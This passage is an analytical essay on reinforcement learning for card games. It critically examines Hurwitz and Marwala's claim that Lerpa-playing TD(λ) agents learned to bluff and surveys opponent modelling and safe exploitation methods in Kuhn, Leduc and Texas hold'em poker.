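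The inputs feed into 50 hidden units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. For comparison, *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of hidden units in TD-Gammon at 80. The Lerpa network then produces four outputs, which estimate the chances of winning three tricks (A), two tricks (B), one trick (C) and no tricks after staying in (D). The predicted return in chips is

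P = 3A + 2B + C − 3D.

Folding corresponds to low values for all four outputs and a return of zero. To decide, the agent calculates P for the situation that would follow each legal choice and usually picks the choice with the highest P.

Hurwitz and Marwala used four outputs instead of a single one that predicted the number of chips directly, partly to keep the errors small and partly because a continuous output would cover results that cannot happen, such as a loss of one or two chips. TD-Gammon also had four outputs, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes as the chances of an ordinary win or a double-value win for each side.

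The update for a network with several outputs comes from *Implementation Details of the TD(λ) Procedure* (Sutton, 1987). Each output has its own error and its own running total of gradients. At the end of a Lerpa hand, the target is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other three.

### How an opponent's fold enters the estimate

Suppose an agent has a middling hand and its network gives A = 0.05, B = 0.15, C = 0.45 and D = 0.35 if nobody else folds. The predicted return from staying in is

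P = 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 − 1.05 = −0.15.

The agent should fold, even though it would win at least one trick 65% of the time, because the penalty for winning none is so large.

Now suppose the agent has the same cards, but staying in makes one opponent fold. With fewer players competing for the three tricks, 0.06 of the probability moves from winning none to winning one. C becomes 0.51 and D becomes 0.29, so

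P = 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.51 − 0.87 = +0.09.

The agent should now play. A small change in the probabilities is enough to change the decision because winning one trick instead of none is worth four chips. Playing is profitable if the opponent folds more than 62.5% of the time.

The network can learn this without predicting that the opponent will fold. At the first decision, the inputs show that an opponent has yet to choose. By the time the agent has played a card, the inputs show whether that opponent stayed in or folded. If the opponent folded, the new estimate of D tends to be lower, and the TD(λ) update lowers the earlier estimate too. If the opponent stayed in, the update usually raises the earlier estimate. Over many hands, the first estimate settles near an average that reflects how often the opponent folds.

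This is implicit anticipation, in which an agent's value estimates come to reflect opponents' likely reactions through experience, without a separate opponent model. A program with an explicit model would estimate the chance of a fold and use it to calculate the value of staying in. The Lerpa network learns only the final value. If an opponent stops folding, the agent's estimates fall only after it has lost chips in enough hands.

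A hand's value also depends on the player's seat. The last player to choose cannot make anyone fold by staying in, so the same cards may be worth playing in an early seat but not in a late one. The player on the dealer's left also leads to the first trick, which can itself be an advantage. A higher estimate for that seat could come from opponents' folds, the lead or both, and the four outputs do not separate these causes. An agent that plays a poor hand from the first seat has therefore not necessarily learned to bluff.

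The hand in this example is closer to a semi-bluff than a pure bluff, because it often wins a trick even when opponents stay in. An agent could learn to play a much worse hand in the same way, but opponents would have to fold more often, or in greater numbers, to offset the larger expected loss.

### Unstable training

Temporal-difference learning is harder to keep stable in a neural network than in a table with a separate entry for every situation. Changing one weight affects many predictions, including those used as targets for others, so errors can build up. Hurwitz writes that attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success had often failed for this reason.

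He and Marwala therefore began with tic-tac-toe, where they could easily tell a good move from a bad one. Each network learned by playing against itself, with a random move 10% of the time. They then tested it on ten positions with clear correct answers. An untrained network solved one or two of them, and five training methods gave these scores:

| Training method | Score out of ten |
|---|---|
| TD(λ) after every move | 5 |
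| Training on a database of positions and later predictions | 4 |
| The same, but with predictions and final results in separate databases | 6 |
| Training only on the results of finished games | 5 |
| Separate databases first, then TD(λ) | 7 |

Plain TD(λ) was fast, but it suffered from what Hurwitz calls "unlearning". The final result of a game corrected the network, but the early moves of the next game partly undid the correction because their targets were only guesses. Starting with a database of known results reduced the problem but did not remove it. The best and worst methods differ by three positions, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Even the best network missed three out of ten in a very simple game.

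Hurwitz and Marwala were more successful at keeping the weights and predictions stable. They used only binary inputs and outputs, kept the values of the network's units between 0 and 1, and set the learning rate between 0.1 and 0.3. Each precaution alone gave no more than a 60% chance of completing 100 training games without instability, but all of them together gave a 98% chance.

The Lerpa agents reused the tic-tac-toe program's TD(λ) update and most of these precautions, but their output units were linear, so their values were unbounded. Hurwitz's dissertation warns against linear outputs because they can cause large errors and instability. They can also produce impossible probabilities, such as a negative chance of winning a trick. Since the agent multiplies the outputs by the number of chips at stake, an error in D has three times the effect of the same error in C.

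One of the agents in *AI Agents for the Dhumbal Card Game* (2025) trained on a rolling store of its 2,000 most recent experiences, much like Hurwitz and Marwala's limited database. It also used a second copy of its network to supply the targets, and updated that copy only every 100 steps so that the targets did not change with every correction.

### The agent that learned never to play

Hurwitz and Marwala first tested a single learning agent, called AIden, against three players who always stayed in and chose their cards at random. AIden lost chips and soon stopped playing hands. After about 40 hands it tried a few more, lost again and then folded for good, behaviour that Hurwitz and Marwala called "cowardice".

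An untrained agent that stays in with every hand should expect to lose chips because of how the game is scored. There are only three tricks, so when all four players stay in, at least one must win none and lose three chips. If the other three win a trick each, the table as a whole breaks even. If two players share the tricks, the table loses three chips in total, and if one player wins them all, it loses six. Folding every hand is therefore better than playing every hand, but it is still a mistake because the agent also folds its good hands.

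An agent that folds every hand has almost no way to discover its mistake. Folding always yields zero, as the agent expects, and it gets no new evidence to correct its low estimates for staying in. Dice rolls kept TD-Gammon exploring, but shuffling the deck cannot do the same for this agent, because it never finds out how its cards would have done.

More random exploration would have brought AIden back into the game, but Hurwitz and Marwala found that it made AIden play too much like its random opponents. Instead, they forced AIden to play its first 200 hands and then let it choose whether to play. After that, it consistently did better than the random players. The Dhumbal agent made a more gradual transition, from entirely random actions to an exploration rate of 1%.

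AIden learned from the forced hands which cards were worth playing, but it could not learn to bluff from them. Its opponents never folded, so it had no way to learn that a weak hand can win by making others fold. Hurwitz and Marwala's evidence of bluffing comes instead from tables where all four players were learning.

### Temporal-difference learning in Hearts

Hearts offers better evidence that input design matters. It is also a trick-taking game for four, but each player gets 13 cards and nobody can fold. Players try to avoid taking tricks that contain hearts, which carry one penalty point each, or the queen of spades, which carries 13. In *Feature Construction for Reinforcement Learning in Hearts*, Sturtevant and White (2007) trained a player using temporal-difference learning with λ = 0.75. It had no hidden layer, and its estimate was a weighted sum of yes-or-no facts about the game.

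A list of which player holds or has taken each card contains 416 facts and describes the game completely. However, a weighted sum of these facts cannot easily show even whether a player has the lowest remaining heart, because that depends on several cards at once. The ten of hearts, for example, is safe to lead only when all the lower hearts have gone. Hurwitz and Marwala dealt with the same issue by using inputs that compare each card on the table with the agent's own cards.

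Sturtevant and White wrote 60 useful facts about the game, such as whether the player with the queen of spades has any other spades. They then had the computer generate every combination of up to four of them, 523,685 in all. The learner's first task was to avoid taking the queen in games against an expert program that searched ahead and used hand-tuned evaluations. It could not match the expert with single facts, pairs or groups of three, but it won with groups of four. The learning rule was the same each time, so the improvement came from the inputs.

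*Learning To Play Hearts*, an earlier draft by Sturtevant and White, reports that groups of three facts were also enough to beat the expert. Both versions report that single facts and pairs were not enough. The weights also made sense in the game. The strongest sign that the learner would avoid the queen was having the lead and a low spade while the player with the queen had no other spades. Leading the low spade then forces that player to play the queen.

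For the full game, Sturtevant and White combined the 12,000 most useful features from separate training on hearts and on the queen. According to the draft, a version that learned from self-play and one that learned against the expert both beat the expert by about a point per hand. The self-play version also beat the expert-trained version by about a point per hand. Sturtevant and White suggested that the expert-trained version had not encountered enough different situations because it had trained only against the expert. A learner's estimates depend on the opponents it trains against, and two learners that do equally well against one opponent may do very differently against another.

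Weighted sums of this kind are still in use. *Temporal-Difference Learning for Dragonchess* (2026) describes a program that plays a chess variant and learned the weights of 40 features from 22,000 games of self-play, with λ = 0.7.

Unlike the Lerpa agents, the Hearts player learned with all four hands visible, a difference that matters a great deal for bluffing. To play the real game, it would generate possible hands for its opponents, work out a good move for each deal as if all cards were visible, and combine the results. Sturtevant kept this sampling of hidden hands in a later program and named better opponent modelling as the likely next improvement.

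Because everyone could see the Hearts player's hand, its estimates could not include any benefit from misleading an opponent. The Lerpa network had only the information available to a player at the table, and its opponents could not see its cards. Their folds could therefore affect its estimates, which made it possible for the network to learn to bluff.

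## What the Lerpa experiments showed

The evidence that the Lerpa agents bluffed comes from a small set of simulations. Hurwitz's dissertation includes both Lerpa papers as chapters, and a later book chapter repeats the same results and example. A claim that appears in all of these publications therefore has no more support than a claim that appears in one.

### Learners against random players and each other

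In the first experiment, AIden did consistently better than three random players after its 200 forced hands. This is weak evidence of skill, because those opponents never folded and an agent could beat them just by folding its bad hands.

Hurwitz and Marwala used the next experiment, a contest between four learners, to choose the agents' settings. In results averaged over 30 hands, the leading agent started losing after about 300 games and again after about 900, but recovered both times. Hurwitz and Marwala took this as a sign that it was adapting to its opponents.

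Luck is a simpler explanation. An agent can win or lose three chips on a single hand. If the standard deviation is about two chips per hand, a 30-hand average will typically vary by nearly 0.4 of a chip through chance alone. Even an agent that never changed its play would have bad stretches and recover from them.

In a third comparison, over 200 hands, four learners at one table earned far more than a single learner among random players. Hurwitz and Marwala concluded that agents learn much better against intelligent opponents, as people do. They also noted that the more experienced agents folded bad hands and so lost fewer chips.

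Folding alone could produce much of this difference, because the simulation is not a zero-sum game. The chips that losing players pay disappear instead of going into the next pot, and the agents' scores also leave out the dealer's payment. The combined score of the table is therefore three chips, minus three for every player who stays in and wins no tricks:

| Players who stay in | Possible combined score in chips |
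|---|---|
| 4 | 0, −3 or −6 |
| 3 | +3, 0 or −3 |
| 2 | +3 or 0 |
| 1 | +3 |

When a learner at a table of random players stays in, it always competes with three rivals for three tricks. At a table of learners, some rivals fold, which raises the combined score even if nobody plays their cards better. To find out which training produced the better player, Hurwitz and Marwala could have put a learner from each table into the same game, as Sturtevant and White did with their two Hearts players.

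### Replaying the same deal

Hurwitz and Marwala also dealt all four hands in advance and had the agents play them repeatedly. In one run, an agent kept losing three chips. It briefly got a better result at one point, apparently because the winning agent explored a different move. This explanation is plausible, because an agent that makes three decisions per game and explores 1% of the time has about an even chance of making at least one random choice in 25 games. At about game 25, the losing agent changed its play.

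The run shows that an agent can learn from repeated losses. It is weaker evidence that the agents were adapting to each other, since the loser could have learned the same thing against opponents whose play never changed.

Hurwitz and Marwala considered a deal "solved" once all four agents played it the same way every time, and compared this to an equilibrium. But an agent can also play badly the same way every time, as AIden did when it folded every hand. A better check would be to hold three agents' policies fixed and try every alternative for the fourth. A player in Lerpa can only fold or play three cards in one of six orders, so there are at most seven possibilities to try against fixed opponents who don't randomise.

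A more serious problem is that replaying a deal removes most of the hidden information. Normally, a player who knows its own three cards and the trump card faces about 158 billion possible combinations of opposing hands. When the deal never changes, only one of them occurs. The network still does not receive the other players' cards as inputs, but its estimates come to reflect them because the same cards produce the results every time.

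Hurwitz and Marwala proposed a second design that fixes one agent's hand and deals new cards to the other three. The agent plays until its behaviour is consistent and its average return is at least zero, since a negative return would mean it should fold. They called the result the "dominant strategy" for that hand, but in game theory a dominant strategy is at least as good as any other whatever the opponents do. This method could find a best response to three particular learners, but a return above zero only shows that playing is better than folding.

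The second design is more realistic for the agent with the fixed hand, but it is still unsuitable for studying bluffs, because a bluff can only keep working if the player sometimes has good cards. If one player has the same weak cards in every game, opponents that continue to learn will find out that this player never has a strong hand when it stays in.

### Aggressive and cautious agents

Hurwitz and Marwala gave some agents a "personality" by changing the penalty in the formula for the predicted return. The usual penalty is 3D, where D is the estimated chance of winning no tricks. An aggressive agent subtracts 2D instead, and a cautious one subtracts 4D. For a hand that can win at most one trick, the break-even chance of winning it is three-quarters with the usual penalty, two-thirds for the aggressive agent, and four-fifths for the cautious one.

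The middling hand in the previous section had a 35% chance of winning no tricks, or 29% if an opponent folded. The three agents would value it as follows:

| Agent | Predicted return if nobody folds | Predicted return if one opponent folds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (−3D) | −0.15 | +0.09 |
| Aggressive (−2D) | +0.20 | +0.38 |
| Cautious (−4D) | −0.50 | −0.20 |

Only the ordinary agent's decision depends on whether the opponent folds. The aggressive agent plays the hand either way, and the cautious agent folds it. A player who wins no tricks still loses three chips, so the aggressive agent loses an average of 0.15 chips with this hand if nobody folds. It would play the hand even against opponents who never folded, so it isn't bluffing, although an observer might think it was.

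With new cards in each game, the other agents learned to treat the aggressive agent as less dangerous when it stayed in, and to be very wary of the cautious agent. This makes sense because an agent that plays only very good hands reveals more about its cards by staying in. The result is also some of the best evidence of implicit anticipation in the Lerpa experiments, since the network's inputs identify which player has stayed in. However, Hurwitz and Marwala give no figures for how often the other agents folded.

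The results also do not show whether agents stayed in with weaker hands when a cautious player had yet to choose. Cautious players fold more often, so bluffing against them should be more profitable. If agents had played more weak hands in that situation, it would have been much better evidence of bluffing than their wariness after a cautious player had stayed in.

When the agents replayed a fixed deal, their personalities made no difference to the result. Hurwitz and Marwala attributed this to the problem never changing. An agent that has learned it will certainly lose every trick predicts a return of −2, −3 or −4, depending on its personality, and folds in each case. The size of the penalty affects the decision only when the result is uncertain, and replaying the deal had removed most of that uncertainty.

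### The reported bluff

The only bluff that Hurwitz and Marwala describe also comes from a deal that the agents played repeatedly. Three of the agents had the same names as the random players in the first experiment, but here all four were learners. Diamonds were trumps, and the players chose in this order:

| Player | Cards | Decision at first |
|---|---|---|
| Randy | One low trump and two low cards | Stays in |
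| Ronald | Nothing of value | Folds |
| Roderick | One high trump and an ace from another suit | Folds |
| AIden | Two high trumps and a jack from another suit | Stays in |

AIden won all three tricks, so Randy lost three chips. After this happened repeatedly, Randy stopped playing the hand. Roderick then immediately started to play, which Hurwitz and Marwala saw as proof that Randy's bluff had kept Roderick from playing.

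Their argument has five steps:

1. Randy has a weak hand but stays in, which makes the hand look strong.
2. Roderick folds a better hand when Randy stays in and plays it when Randy folds, so Randy's decision causes Roderick's fold.
3. Nobody programmed or prompted the agents to behave this way.
4. If bluffing is a matter of playing the odds, the agents must have learned each other's patterns and included them in their estimates. If bluffing is purely psychological, the agents must have developed psyches.
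5. In either case, the agents have learned to bluff.

The second step provides the strongest evidence. The deal was the same before and after the switch, and AIden still had a powerful hand and had yet to choose. If Roderick changed his decision in the next game, the chance that he was exploring at random is at most 1%. His network had evidently learned to value his cards differently depending on what Randy did.

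But Roderick may not have believed that Randy was strong. When Randy folds, Roderick has one fewer rival for the three tricks. Randy also had the right to lead the first card, and when he and Ronald both fold, that right should pass to Roderick, who can lead his ace. Each change makes Roderick's hand more valuable, even if Randy's decision gives no information about Randy's cards.

The argument fails between the fourth and fifth steps. Roderick's switch shows that Roderick had learned to respond to Randy. But Randy's play was a learned bluff only if Randy had learned to rely on that response, and the example gives no evidence of this.

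Hurwitz and Marwala's own description suggests a different reason for Randy's decision. They note that Randy has the lead and a trump that could win a trick, although the risk is high for a small reward. An agent that overestimated its chance of winning a trick would stay in whether or not anyone folded. Exploration could also explain a single decision to play. At an exploration rate of 1%, it is less likely to explain a long series of them, but Hurwitz and Marwala do not say how many games Randy played before he stopped.

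The four tests for a learned bluff give a mixed result:

| Test | Evidence from the Lerpa hand |
|---|---|
| The hand is weak if contested | Probably passes. Randy won no tricks against AIden, though a low trump can sometimes win one. |
| The action causes folds | Passes for this deal. Roderick folded when Randy stayed in and played when Randy folded. |
| The agent's preference depends on those folds | No evidence. Overvaluing the cards or the lead would produce the same decision. |
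| The behaviour persists after learning and exploration stop | Not tested. Randy gave up the play while he was still learning. |

Roderick's fold did not save Randy any chips either, because AIden stayed in and won every trick. The bluff could have made money on this deal only if AIden had folded too, and he had no reason to with two high trumps.

Randy may still have learned to bluff before the replay began. If opponents in ordinary play folded often enough to make his weak hand profitable on average, he was right to stay in, and this deal happened to include an opponent whose hand was too strong to fold. Repeating the deal would teach Randy to stop bluffing, even though the bluff was sound in general. This is the best case for Hurwitz and Marwala's interpretation, but to support it they would need to show how Randy did with similar hands over many different deals.

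They do not report how often agents bluffed with any type of hand, or whether agents trained from different random starting weights behaved the same way. They call the hand a "classic example", which implies there were others, but describe only this one. Hurwitz writes that Lerpa was too complex for a simple objective score like the one he used for tic-tac-toe, so he built a program to replay saved games and judged the agents by watching the replays. Anyone who watches enough games will eventually find some in which a player with a weak hand stays in and a player with a stronger hand folds, even if no agent has learned to bluff.

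### Did the agents call each other's bluffs?

*Learning to Bluff* also claims in its abstract that the agents learned to call each other's bluffs "in free, competitive play", but the paper gives no example. Hurwitz's dissertation makes the same claim in the abstract of the corresponding chapter, again without an example.

Marwala and Hurwitz's 2009 book chapter, *A Multi-Agent Approach to Bluffing*, makes the claim in its introduction and then describes the same hand with Randy and Roderick. Roderick does not call a bluff in that hand, because he starts to play only after Randy has folded. AIden stays in against Randy, but he has two high trumps and would probably play them against anyone. Better evidence would be an agent that began to stay in with middling hands after an opponent started playing weak ones more often.

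*Skull and Roses*, a later bachelor's thesis by Ditu at the University of Groningen, cites the book chapter as showing that agents can bluff effectively and recognise each other's bluffs.

### The argument against game theory

Hurwitz and Marwala present their agents as a way to study games that game theory cannot handle. They write that game theory does a very poor job of including opponents' strategies when it evaluates a game. But game theory defines a best response in terms of the opponents' strategies. Kuhn's analysis of three-card poker, for example, calculates the value of betting a jack from how often the opponent calls with a queen.

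They also argue that game theory produces fixed solutions, which opponents can learn to predict and exploit. Hurwitz illustrates the theory with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects separately decide whether to confess. A suspect who confesses serves five years instead of ten if the other also confesses, and goes free instead of serving one year if the other stays silent. Confessing is therefore the dominant strategy, so a rational suspect is easy to predict.

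Poker is different because an equilibrium policy can randomise. An opponent who knows that the second player in Kuhn poker bluffs with a jack one time in three still can't tell whether a particular bet is a bluff, and can't gain by adapting. Hurwitz and Marwala cite Bellman and Blackwell's 1949 game-theory paper on bluffing for the two opposing views of what a bluff is.

The objection that real players are not always rational is more reasonable, because an equilibrium policy does not adapt to a weak opponent's mistakes. But researchers can also use game theory to find the best response to a foolish policy, including the policy of an agent whose formula has the wrong penalty.

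Hurwitz and Marwala also claim that game theory cannot deal with more than two or three players, or with complex games, but John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, however many players it has. Finding an equilibrium can be extremely difficult, which was a good practical reason to try simulation in 2007. Researchers soon made progress on two-player games. Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, essentially solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes in 2015. Mike Johanson, one of its developers, said in Popular Science's *The Computer That Taught Itself To Bluff* that the group had already built a program that could beat human experts in 2008.

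The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy has in two-player zero-sum poker would not apply to the Lerpa simulation, which has four players and is not zero-sum. Learning by simulation is therefore a sensible way to look for good Lerpa strategies. Researchers can still use game theory to check the results by measuring how much any one agent would gain by switching to a best response.

### Experiments with a control

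Hurwitz and Marwala did not compare agents that could benefit from bluffing with agents that could not. Ditu tried such a comparison in Skull and Roses. Each player has three roses and a skull and places some of these cards face down. The players then bid on how many cards they can turn over without finding a skull, and the highest bidder has to try, beginning with their own cards. A player with a skull on top can bluff by bidding in the hope that the opponent will bid higher and turn over the skull.

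Ditu's agents used Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Each of his two-player tests ran 100 simulations of 1,000 rounds, with cards placed at random. In one test, Ditu programmed one player to bluff 60% of the time when its top card was a skull, or in about 15% of all rounds. This player won an average of 505 rounds out of 1,000 against an ordinary learner, a small but statistically significant advantage. When the player bluffed regardless of its top card, bluffing more often made its results worse.

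These bluffs came from a rule that Ditu wrote, so they are not evidence that an agent can learn to bluff unprompted. In a more relevant test, he banned one player from bidding more than it could safely turn over and left the other free to bluff. Each won almost exactly half the rounds, and Ditu concluded that the unrestricted learner rarely bluffed. But the simplified code in his thesis applies the ban backwards, because it leaves risky bids unchanged and can raise safe ones. If the full program had the same error, the equal results would not show whether the learner bluffed.

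A similar experiment could have settled the question in Lerpa. Four agents would train on new deals in every game. The researcher would then fix their weights, turn off exploration and record how often the first player stayed in with each kind of weak hand. Replaying each deal once with that player folding would show how many of the opponents' folds its decision to stay in had caused. With their weights fixed, the agents could not learn the hidden cards from the replay.

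The researcher would also train a second group whose opponents could fold but could not see whether earlier players had stayed in, so an agent could not make them fold by staying in with a weak hand. This would be a better control than opponents who never fold because competition for tricks would be more similar between the groups. The player with the first choice would still lead the first card in both groups, so the lead could not explain a difference between them.

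Each group would need perhaps 20 training runs from different random starting weights. With 1,000 weak hands in each run, a bluffing rate of about 10% would have a standard error of roughly one percentage point, small enough to reveal a large difference between the groups. The experiment could have been run in 2006, because Hurwitz's software let a researcher insert a chosen situation at any point in a game. Agents like Randy would stay in with weak hands about equally often in both groups if they did so only because they overvalued their cards or the lead. If they had learned to bluff, they would play those hands much less often when their opponents could not react.

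## Anticipating an opponent

The "anticipation" that Hurwitz and Marwala reported in their Lerpa agents can mean at least four things, and a program can do one of them without the others. In Kuhn poker, a player who has checked with a queen and now faces a bet might rely on any of these:

- Inferring the hidden card. The bettor must have the king or the jack, and at equilibrium there is a one-in-four chance that it is the jack.
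- Expecting the average reaction of the opponents met in training. This is the implicit anticipation of the Lerpa agents. If those opponents bluffed often, the agent will value a call highly against everyone.
- Modelling one particular opponent. The player has watched this bettor and estimated how often they bluff.
- Playing an equilibrium policy. The player calls one time in three, whoever the bettor is, and does not need a forecast.

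An early poker program by Korb, Nicholson and Jitnah, described in *Bayesian Poker* (1999), mainly inferred the opponent's hidden cards, sorting the possible hands into broad classes. It also updated its model of the opponent's strategy from how often the opponent took each action, but its developers reported little improvement from this. Programs that play close to equilibrium also infer hidden cards, but as Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out in *AlphaExploitem*, these programs ignore what happened in earlier hands.

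### Estimating how an opponent plays

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker always bets a king after a check, and bets a jack with an unknown probability b. The first player's starting belief, called a prior, is that every value of b from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In this example, both players show their cards after every hand, and the second player has bluffed with six of the eight jacks they held after a check.

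Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of these observations, which is proportional to b⁶(1 − b)². The result is the posterior, an updated belief about b, and its average is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.7. Calling with a queen earns (2b − 2)/(1 + b) on average and folding earns −1, so calling is better by

(3b − 1)/(1 + b),

or about 0.65 chips when b is 0.7. Eight jacks are a small sample, but they are enough for this decision. Calling is right whenever b is above 1/3, and the posterior gives a probability of less than 1% that it is lower.

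In ordinary poker, cards stay hidden when someone folds, so simply counting an opponent's bluffs is misleading. Suppose the opponent bluffs with a third of jacks, while the first player calls with every king and a third of queens. The first player sees every jack the opponent checks, because those hands go to a showdown, but only two-thirds of the jacks the opponent bets, because successful bluffs end in a fold. Bluffs then make up only a quarter of the jacks the first player sees.

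In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005) deal with this by treating the two endings differently. After a showdown, they multiply the probability of each possible opponent strategy by the chance that it would have taken those actions with those cards. After a fold, they multiply by the sum of this chance over every hand the opponent could have held. In the Kuhn example, if the first player folds a queen to a bet, the opponent had either a king, which always bets, or a jack, which bets with probability b. The multiplier is therefore proportional to 1 + b, which raises the estimate of b slightly. A bluff that the first player sees raises it much more.

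In Leduc hold'em, Southey and colleagues gave each information set its own prior. This does not work in Texas hold'em, where a player almost never sees the same information set twice. For that game, a poker expert described whole strategies with ten numbers, five for how the opponent plays and five for how the opponent thinks the program plays. One of the numbers is the opponent's bluffing rate as a fraction of the equilibrium rate. Because the numbers describe the whole strategy, evidence from one situation can change the forecast for others.

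An exact calculation over all possible strategies was too slow. The program instead drew 1,000 strategies from the prior before each match and updated their probabilities after every hand. Southey and colleagues tried three ways to use the result:

- Bayesian best response plays whatever earns the most against all 1,000 strategies, weighted by their probabilities.
- Maximum a posteriori response plays the best response to the single most probable strategy.
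- Thompson's response picks one strategy at random, according to the probabilities, and plays the best response to it.

The researchers ran 1,000 matches of 200 hands for each Leduc comparison and 280 matches for Texas hold'em. Against Leduc opponents drawn from the prior, all three methods did better than an equilibrium player and Vexbot, a leading opponent-modelling program of the time. Two of the three reached a steady winning rate within ten hands. In Texas hold'em, the researchers tested only Thompson's response, which did about as well as Vexbot, with a small lead late in the match.

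Southey and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions were favourable, because the opponents came from the same prior that the program started with. They also assumed that an opponent's strategy never changes. But the experiments show one advantage of having a prior. Vexbot relied on observed frequencies alone, and a run of bad luck could lead it to estimate that an opponent always had a winning hand. It would then keep folding and never see the cards that would correct the estimate. AIden, the Lerpa agent that stopped playing, had a similar problem.

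Quick learning is not always accurate learning. In the Leduc matches, one of the 1,000 sampled strategies came to dominate the others within 20 hands. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that this kind of method can settle on the wrong strategy even with unlimited data. His example is an opponent in rock-paper-scissors who plays each option a third of the time. The program has sampled three strategies:

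| Sampled strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

The program does not learn the opponent's strategy, even though the average of the three samples matches it exactly. After 300 games with 100 of each choice, the probability of each sample is proportional to the product of its three choice probabilities, raised to the power of 100. The first sample is then more than 600 times as probable as the third, and this ratio grows with further play, so the program ends up expecting the opponent to play rock a fifth of the time.

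Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies for the most probable one. He tested it as the first player in Kuhn poker, against 100 random opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end it was winning 0.573 chips per hand, almost as much as the 0.576 won by a player who knew each opponent's strategy. The three methods from *Bayes' Bluff* won between 0.537 and 0.557, though they used only ten sampled strategies instead of 1,000. The most favourable equilibrium policy against each opponent won 0.173. All the methods that modelled the opponent did far better than equilibrium play and differed little from one another. But these opponents were unusually easy to beat, since a random strategy folds a king to a bet about half the time.

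Ganzfried proves that his method eventually finds the strategy of an opponent who never changes it, but only if the player keeps collecting enough information. Playing the best response to the current estimate does not guarantee that information. For example, a player who always folds queens sees fewer of the opponent's bluffs.

### The risk of exploiting an opponent

The Kuhn player who estimated b at 0.7 should call with every queen. If the opponent then stops bluffing, each of these calls loses two chips when folding would have lost one. The opponent may even have bluffed early on to encourage such calls. The table shows the first player's average result in chips per hand, assuming that this player always checks at first, calls with every king and folds every jack:

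| How often the first player calls with a queen | Opponent bluffs with 70% of jacks | Opponent never bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (equilibrium) | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| 2/3 | +0.006 | −0.111 |
| Always | +0.067 | −0.167 |

The equilibrium player gets the same result in both cases. Because it does not adjust to its opponent, it gains nothing when that opponent bluffs at the wrong rate. Murgoci and colleagues calculated how equilibrium play does against several flawed Kuhn players, averaged over both seats. Equilibrium play only breaks even against a "maniac" who bets every jack and a "nit" who bets or calls only with a king, while a best response would win a quarter of a chip per hand from either. Equilibrium play wins 0.144 chips per hand from a player who never bets or calls, because folding a king is an outright mistake.

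Calling with every queen gains 0.122 chips per hand compared with equilibrium play if the estimate is right, and loses 0.111 if the opponent has stopped bluffing. Larger games offer better trade-offs between the possible gain and the possible loss. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a way to find them called the restricted Nash response. It changes the game so that, with probability p, the opponent has to follow the program's model of them, and otherwise can play freely. Only the opponent knows which case applies (*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, 2025).

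The program then finds an equilibrium of this modified game. When p is 0, the result is ordinary equilibrium play, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for values in between, no other strategy that is equally or less exploitable wins more against the model.

They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, using models of seven poker programs. They typically built each model from five million hands, far more than anyone could observe in a match. One of the programs, A60, was a failed experiment that played very badly. These are the results of three strategies, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, where a small bet is the fixed bet size in the first two rounds:

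| Strategy | Against A60 | Against a near-equilibrium program | Average against eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −620 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | −45 | +78 |
| Near-equilibrium play | +93 | 0 | +56 |

The best response to A60 lost 701 to another weak program, almost as much as the 750 a player loses by folding every hand. Against A60, the restricted response won about a quarter as much as the best response, but this was still six times as much as near-equilibrium play won. It also lost little to strong opponents.

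Johanson and colleagues also built a player that switched among four of these responses during a match, based on how well each was doing. Over 1,000-hand matches, it won more than near-equilibrium play did against two competition programs that it had no models of. A similar player that chose among four best responses did poorly against the same programs.

With a single value of p, the program relies equally on every part of the model, even if it has seen some situations hundreds of times and others never. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, therefore apply the restriction separately at each information set, so that the response can rely more on the model where there is more data. Other methods change the amount of risk during a match. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that a player can do this in repeated two-player zero-sum games and still guarantee safety.

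Li and Huang (2026) combine several of these ideas in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*. Their program begins with equilibrium play and counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 types of situation in Leduc hold'em. It acts on a difference from equilibrium only when a statistical test shows that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It then computes a restricted response and, before playing it, calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it. If this amount exceeds a fixed budget, the program rejects the response and tries a more cautious one. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but it cannot make the expected loss exceed the budget.

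Li and Huang tested the program against 24 flawed opponents for 800 hands each, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. By the end of a match, it earned an average of 0.209 chips per hand above the game's equilibrium value. A version that used the same estimates but alternated between equilibrium play and a best response earned slightly more, 0.227, but a perfect opponent could have won as much as 2.04 chips per hand from it. Another opponent played badly at first, then switched to a best response once the program started exploiting it. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand against this opponent, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget.

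Caution also limits winnings. A player who knew each opponent's strategy would have earned 1.169 chips per hand. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each type of situation. Against 12 opponents with small flaws spread throughout their play, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. The method also requires an exact calculation of the worst case, which is practical in Leduc but not in full-size poker.

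### Networks that read earlier hands

A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. If the input describes only the current hand, the network will bluff just as often against someone who has called every bet for an hour as against someone who has folded every time. The Lerpa network's input was limited in this way, so fixing its weights, as the fourth test for a learned bluff requires, would have stopped it adapting to new opponents.

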